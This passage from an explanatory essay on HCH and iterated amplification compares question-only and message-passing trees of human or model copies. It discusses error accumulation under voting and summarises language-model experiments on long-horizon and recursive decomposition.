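Designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing an H who already knows calculus, because every copy starts with everything she knows and needs no reading time to learn it. This works for skills people already have, provided that one person can have all those the task requires, but not for a skill that the tree has to develop for the first time.

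### Skill that H cannot explain

Sometimes H has a skill but cannot divide the work it involves. Christiano gives an example in *Universality and security amplification*, which he credits to Wei Dai. A person has seen many phrases paired with their translations and has learned to predict the translation of a new phrase. She may be able to access this knowledge only by translating something. If she can't describe the intermediate steps, she can't delegate them to copies of herself.

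Christiano proposes to keep dividing such tasks, mainly to protect the copies from texts that would make them malfunction, and to accept that the tree will lose some abilities. If no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the result may be an agent that knows no French and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls this an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases and eight trillion three-word phrases, though most never occur.

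How much gets lost depends on the sentence. For example, with "L'avocat est trop mûr", a copy who sees only "avocat" answers "lawyer or avocado", and one who sees only "mûr" answers "ripe or mature". Their parent can work out from these answers that the sentence is probably about an avocado. All the knowledge she needs is in a dictionary or is common sense. More may be lost when she has to decide whether a character in a novel sounds rude or just tired, because somebody who knows French well may hear it at once in the whole sentence without being able to name the word that conveys it.

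Pointers to data don't solve this problem. In Christiano's example, the sentence is already behind a pointer, [x], and the translation gets worse because no copy is supposed to read all of it. Letting a copy read whole sentences would fix this in both kinds of tree. A 30-word sentence takes about eight seconds to read, and a copy who knows French can translate it in one step.

With 15 minutes per task, longer texts raise the same difficulty. A 100,000-word novel takes seven hours to read. A translator who has read all of it has a feeling for the narrator's voice that she might not be able to put into a style guide. Each copy can read at most about a twenty-eighth of the novel in her 15 minutes, even with pointers to the rest. Only an agent who keeps her state of mind between messages could read the whole book, and she would need 29 messages.

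Christiano accepts that a group of impoverished overseers will never solve certain problems, including some that individual people can solve. He leaves open whether a large enough group could still become arbitrarily smart. He thinks the loss may be acceptable if the system learns to use information in its environment well, including what human experts know. In a question-only tree, this means adding to the library. H can look up "avocat" in a dictionary, or send the whole sentence to a translator outside the tree, who may then read what no copy of H is allowed to read.

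## Experiments with people and language models

No known experiment directly compares question-only HCH with message-passing HCH. Such a test would give both kinds of tree the same tasks, workers and total time. The closest experiments each test one part of the emulation, such as passing the state on as text or replacing a long input with a pointer. Most of them use language models because a model, unlike a person, can be started thousands of times from exactly the same state.

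### Relays and organizations of people

Ought's scheme in which workers take turns and leave notes is a relay. With three workers it looks like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first. Each worker receives the problem x, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. Relay programming applies this plan to software. Each programmer works for a few minutes with only her predecessors' notes, so the notes, including any unfinished code, are the whole state. This is a form of replay that passes on a summary instead of the full record.

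A relay alone cannot show how much the question-only rules hurt performance. It could fail because the notes left out something important, because a few minutes was too little time to read them, or because the problem was too hard for these programmers even without the relay. Giving one programmer the same total time to work alone would test the last explanation. A second relay, in which programmers could also ask their predecessors questions, would show how much follow-up messages help.

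Human organizations provide indirect evidence, but alignment researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Sceptics expect HCH to have the same coordination problems as companies, above all with credit assignment, or working out which contributions made a project succeed or fail. Defenders reply that credit assignment goes wrong in companies because people want more credit than they deserve, whereas copies of H all want the same thing. In economic models, too, most inefficiencies in organizations come from conflicting interests.

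Some experience counts against this reply. Startups of about twenty people can have trouble coordinating even when hardly anyone is manipulating how credit is assigned. In one shared house early in the covid pandemic, housemates who trusted each other spent hours every week negotiating which risks were acceptable. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. It had taken so long because explaining how much one person valued an evening out, and how much the risk mattered to another, was tedious, not because anyone was cheating. The charge made those explanations unnecessary. HCH has unlimited labour for such explanations, but the tree also has to organize that labour.

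All this is little help in choosing between the two kinds of HCH. People in a startup remember yesterday's work, ask colleagues follow-up questions and share documents, so a startup is much closer to message passing. Its troubles suggest that memory and follow-up messages don't guarantee good coordination, but not how much worse the same people would do without them.

### How errors accumulate

Ought points out that the more calls a tree makes to H, the more likely at least one is to fail. A careful parent may notice a wrong answer, but a single unnoticed mistake can ruin a long computation. If each step fails independently with probability e, the chance that s steps all succeed is (1 − e)ˢ. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time.

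H can reduce the error rate by asking three copies and taking the majority answer. This fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of 3e² − 2e³, or about three in a million. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to 99.7%. This is still not enough for a million steps, because about three of them would go wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a better rule. They kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong answer to choose from, which is the worst case, it wins with probability

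eᵏ / (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% per call, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for each step | Average calls per step | 1,000 steps all correct | 1,048,575 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 99.7% | 4% |
| Lead of two votes | About 2 | 99.9% | 35% |
| Lead of three votes | About 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three takes hardly more votes than a fixed vote of three, since the first three answers nearly always agree and H needs extra votes only when they don't. The required lead also grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

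Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Earlier tests had asked models to write out the whole solution, and the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more. Meyerson's group used 20 disks and made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on every move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system accepted a move once it led by three votes, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

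This experiment used the method of writing the whole configuration into each question, with an ordinary program passing it from one call to the next. The result shows that fresh copies can continue a very long computation from text alone. But the text was only 20 numbers in three lists and one previous move, and it didn't grow. The program could also reject any answer in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. There is no such test for a half-finished argument, and nobody can be sure that a few lines contain everything the next worker needs.

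The prompt also included the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan without also testing whether they can invent one.

Their experiments with multiplication come closer to HCH. One group of agents split a product into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, and other agents voted on the proposals and the answers. Trees five levels deep, with enough votes, solved every product of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The agents worked out how to split the problems themselves, but arithmetic has well-known ways to do this, and copies who get the same product write the same digits. Good answers to an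 open-ended question rarely match word for word, so somebody has to judge which answers mean the same thing before counting votes, and that judgement can also be wrong.

Small steps matter for voting as well as for reading time. If a single call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same error rate, only about one response in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and H would need several correct responses to identify the right answer by voting.

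### When copies make the same mistake

The calculations above assume that the copies err independently, but identical copies who receive identical questions may all make the same mistake. Suppose that a single call fails 0.1% of the time on average. This could mean that every step has a 0.1% chance of failure, or that every copy fails on one step in 1,000 and none fails on the rest. With one call per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 randomly chosen steps is about 37% in both cases. Taking the majority answer of three calls at each step raises this to 99.7% in the first case but leaves it at 37% in the second.

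More votes can make a wrong answer more likely to win. If 60% of copies give the same wrong answer at a step, that answer wins 77% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and 98% of the time when a lead of ten is required.

The Hanoi experiment found some errors of this kind. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. At about one error per 1,000 steps, each run would have had about ten errors, so most errors were not shared. But a trial of this size can easily miss a trap that occurs once in 100,000 steps. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the program accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers of more than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word)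 and answers in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the list for one peg was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The top disk was 2, but some copies took it to be 14 and moved disk 13 onto the peg. Some of them added 13 to the front of the list and others to the end, so the program counted the same mistaken move as two different answers. The correct answer won, but it might have won less easily if the mistaken copies had all written the result the same way.

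Voting also conflicts with the assumption that H is deterministic, because a deterministic H gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question. Memoization has the same effect. H can avoid this problem by adding a different random seed to each of the three questions, and later copies can still reproduce the majority answer.

Different seeds help with slips, but not with a misleading question or a false belief that every copy shares. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which might help with misleading questions. To correct a shared false belief, H would have to consult somebody with a different education, and the tree would no longer consist of copies of one person.

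The whole computation may also go wrong, Ought worries, even if every worker acts sensibly on what she sees, because nobody sees enough of it. Voting wouldn't catch this, since several voters with the same narrow view would approve the same step. Ought has proposed keeping every workspace open after its first answer, so that later workers can improve the answer. The system would mark everything that relied on the old answer as out of date, and somebody would revise that work. The question-only rules don't allow this, but H can still ask new copies to review an answer and then repeat the original question with their objections attached.

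### Reasoning from the last few pages

The Hanoi puzzle has an obvious state to write down. For most reasoning, it is less clear what the next worker needs. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested how much of its reasoning a language model can forget. They divided the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, their program erased everything except the question, about a hundred tokens from the beginning that might contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then continued with up to 4,000 new tokens. Over five chunks, it could write 24,000 tokens of reasoning without ever seeing more than about a third of them at once.

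They trained a small model in this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. A second copy received the same kind of training but could always see all 24,000 tokens. The model with chunks scored higher than this copy on three sets of competition problems, and as well or slightly better on tests of science and programming. A third copy, which could write only 8,000 tokens in total, did 5.5% worse than the model with chunks, so longer reasoning helped even when the model couldn't see all of it at once.

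This is replay with most of the record thrown away, which avoids most of the rereading. To write 96,000 tokens, the model needs 23 chunks and rereads 88,000 tokens. If it reread the full record at each of the 22 cuts, it would reread 1.1 million. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on a single H100 chip with their method and 27 months if the model kept the full record.

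How much text the model must carry over depends on the model and the problem. In tests without special training, several models from the R1-Distill family did about equally well whether the program kept 1,000 or 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens. Qwen3, a larger model built for longer texts, did better on mathematics and programming when the program kept more. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget. Evidently, a cap can be so tight that the worker spends her time working out where she left off.

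The researchers also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords. A solver has to remember the words already found, which may be far back in the record. On 7 × 7 grids, two untrained models did about as well with chunks as without, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse with chunks. The researchers' explanation is that the state can outgrow the text carried over. That may not be the full explanation, because a finished 14 × 14 grid has at most 196 letters, which would fit into 4,000 tokens many times over. An untrained model doesn't anticipate the cut, so it may not copy the grid out again in time.

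Training can teach a model to leave better notes, but this depends on the reward. If a model gets a mathematics problem wrong because it lost a note, it gets no reward and can learn to keep such notes. In open-ended work, it may take years to find out whether the answer was right, and longer to trace a failure to a missing note. The problems in these tests were also short enough to repeat in every chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues concede that the method could never work for finding information in a long text, where the model needs access to the whole text.

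### Isolated questions and full records

A fresh copy with a short question sees less than one who has the record of everything above her, which can be an advantage when the copy is a trained model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the work on recursive models that uses the same construction as Hubinger's proof. It reports on models trained on identical computations in two forms. In the recursive form, each subproblem started in an empty context and only its answer went back to the parent. In the other form, the model saw every step of every subproblem in one long text.

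One example is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. The answers are 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. In the recursive form, the copy who squares the number sees only "square 4", while in the long text the model also sees the outer problem and everything that came before.

On new problems like those in training, the recursive models needed fewer examples, but the models with the full text caught up when they had enough. On computations only somewhat longer than those in training, those models failed badly, while the recursive models stayed accurate at much greater lengths. The full text contains everything the recursive models are given, and Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger model could pick out the relevant part and apply the same rule. But training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples. If every training problem ended with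 "add 0", for example, a model could learn to copy the last intermediate result instead of adding. The recursive models can't learn shortcuts that depend on the surrounding text because they aren't given it.

For iterated amplification, this counts against Vaniver's proposal to attach the whole chain of earlier questions to every subquestion. The trained model might learn to infer the answer from the surrounding context, and then fail when that context changes.

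However, the experiment assumes that every subproblem contains all the information needed to solve it, so isolating a copy cannot deprive it of anything useful. In the lake example, the copy lacked something that only her caller knew. The experiment also never lets a copy ask its caller questions, so it compares isolated questions with a full record rather than with message passing.

### Pointers with and without recursion

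*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests something close to pointers. The system stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and a way to access the rest. The model writes short programs that search the variable, cut out pieces and start new calls on them. The system shows the model only the beginning of any long output, so the model has to keep long results in variables too. A program can also start thousands of calls in a loop, so the model doesn't have to write out each question.

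The researchers switched the stored input and the calls on and off separately. The scores below list GPT-5 first and Qwen3-Coder second. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls it started.

| Set-up | Questions about code | Search in 1,000 documents | Labelling every line | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 44 / 36 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Calls, but the input in the prompt | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 32 | 28.4 / 0.1 |
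| Stored input, no calls | 58 / 66 | 88 / 46 | 36 / 43.5 | 43.9 / 17.3 |
| Stored input, one level of calls | 62 / 56 | 91.3 / 44.7 | 56 / 48 | 58 / 23.1 |
| Stored input, two levels | 66 / 54 | 92 / 68 | 56.5 / 26 | 65.5 / 19 |
| Stored input, three levels | 58 / 44 | 92 / 68.7 | 58 / 32 | 76 / 21.1 |

The document search shows most clearly why pointers are useful. The documents contain 6 to 11 million tokens, but GPT-5 can read only 272,000 at once, so calls don't help if the first model has to receive the whole input in its prompt. With the input in a variable, GPT-5 answers 88% of the questions correctly without calls, and calls add only a few points. This agrees with the proof that a question-only tree cannot receive a long text from outside.

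Recursion matters more when every part of the input needs some judgement. To label thousands of lines by meaning, a model without calls has to read them all itself or write a program that looks for keywords. On this task, GPT-5 scored 44 with no special system, 36 with only the stored input, and 56 with the stored input and one level of calls. Comparing all pairs requires even more small judgements, and GPT-5 improved on that task with every added level.

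Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more levels of calls. It made many programming errors, and Zhang and colleagues explain that each further level can repeat them. A deep tree therefore needs workers who are reliable at delegating work as well as doing it.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the labelling test has only 50 tasks and the test with pairs only 20. The second row also comes from a different system, so it differs from the rows below in more than the stored input. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher in every row.

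The system resembles Hubinger's version of HCH with pointers to texts, because the parent cannot ask a finished call another question. The experiment therefore supports pointers to data but does not test pointers to agents. A question-only tree with a read-only library could do much of the same work. It would have to recompute intermediate results or paste them into questions, but in these tests most of those results were short labels or lists. A team writing a long report would have to pass on much more.

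Zhang and colleagues also tried problems made up of many smaller, interdependent problems, which are difficult because of the reasoning they require, not their length. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the recursive system. With the recursive system, its score rose from 36.6% to 93% in chess but fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the recursive system beat the model alone in every subject, scoring 32% in mathematics, 46% in computer science and 65.6% overall. The same calls and storage thus helped or hurt depending on whether the model had a good way to divide the problem. In open-ended work, often nobody could write such hints, because finding the right subquestions is a large part of the task.
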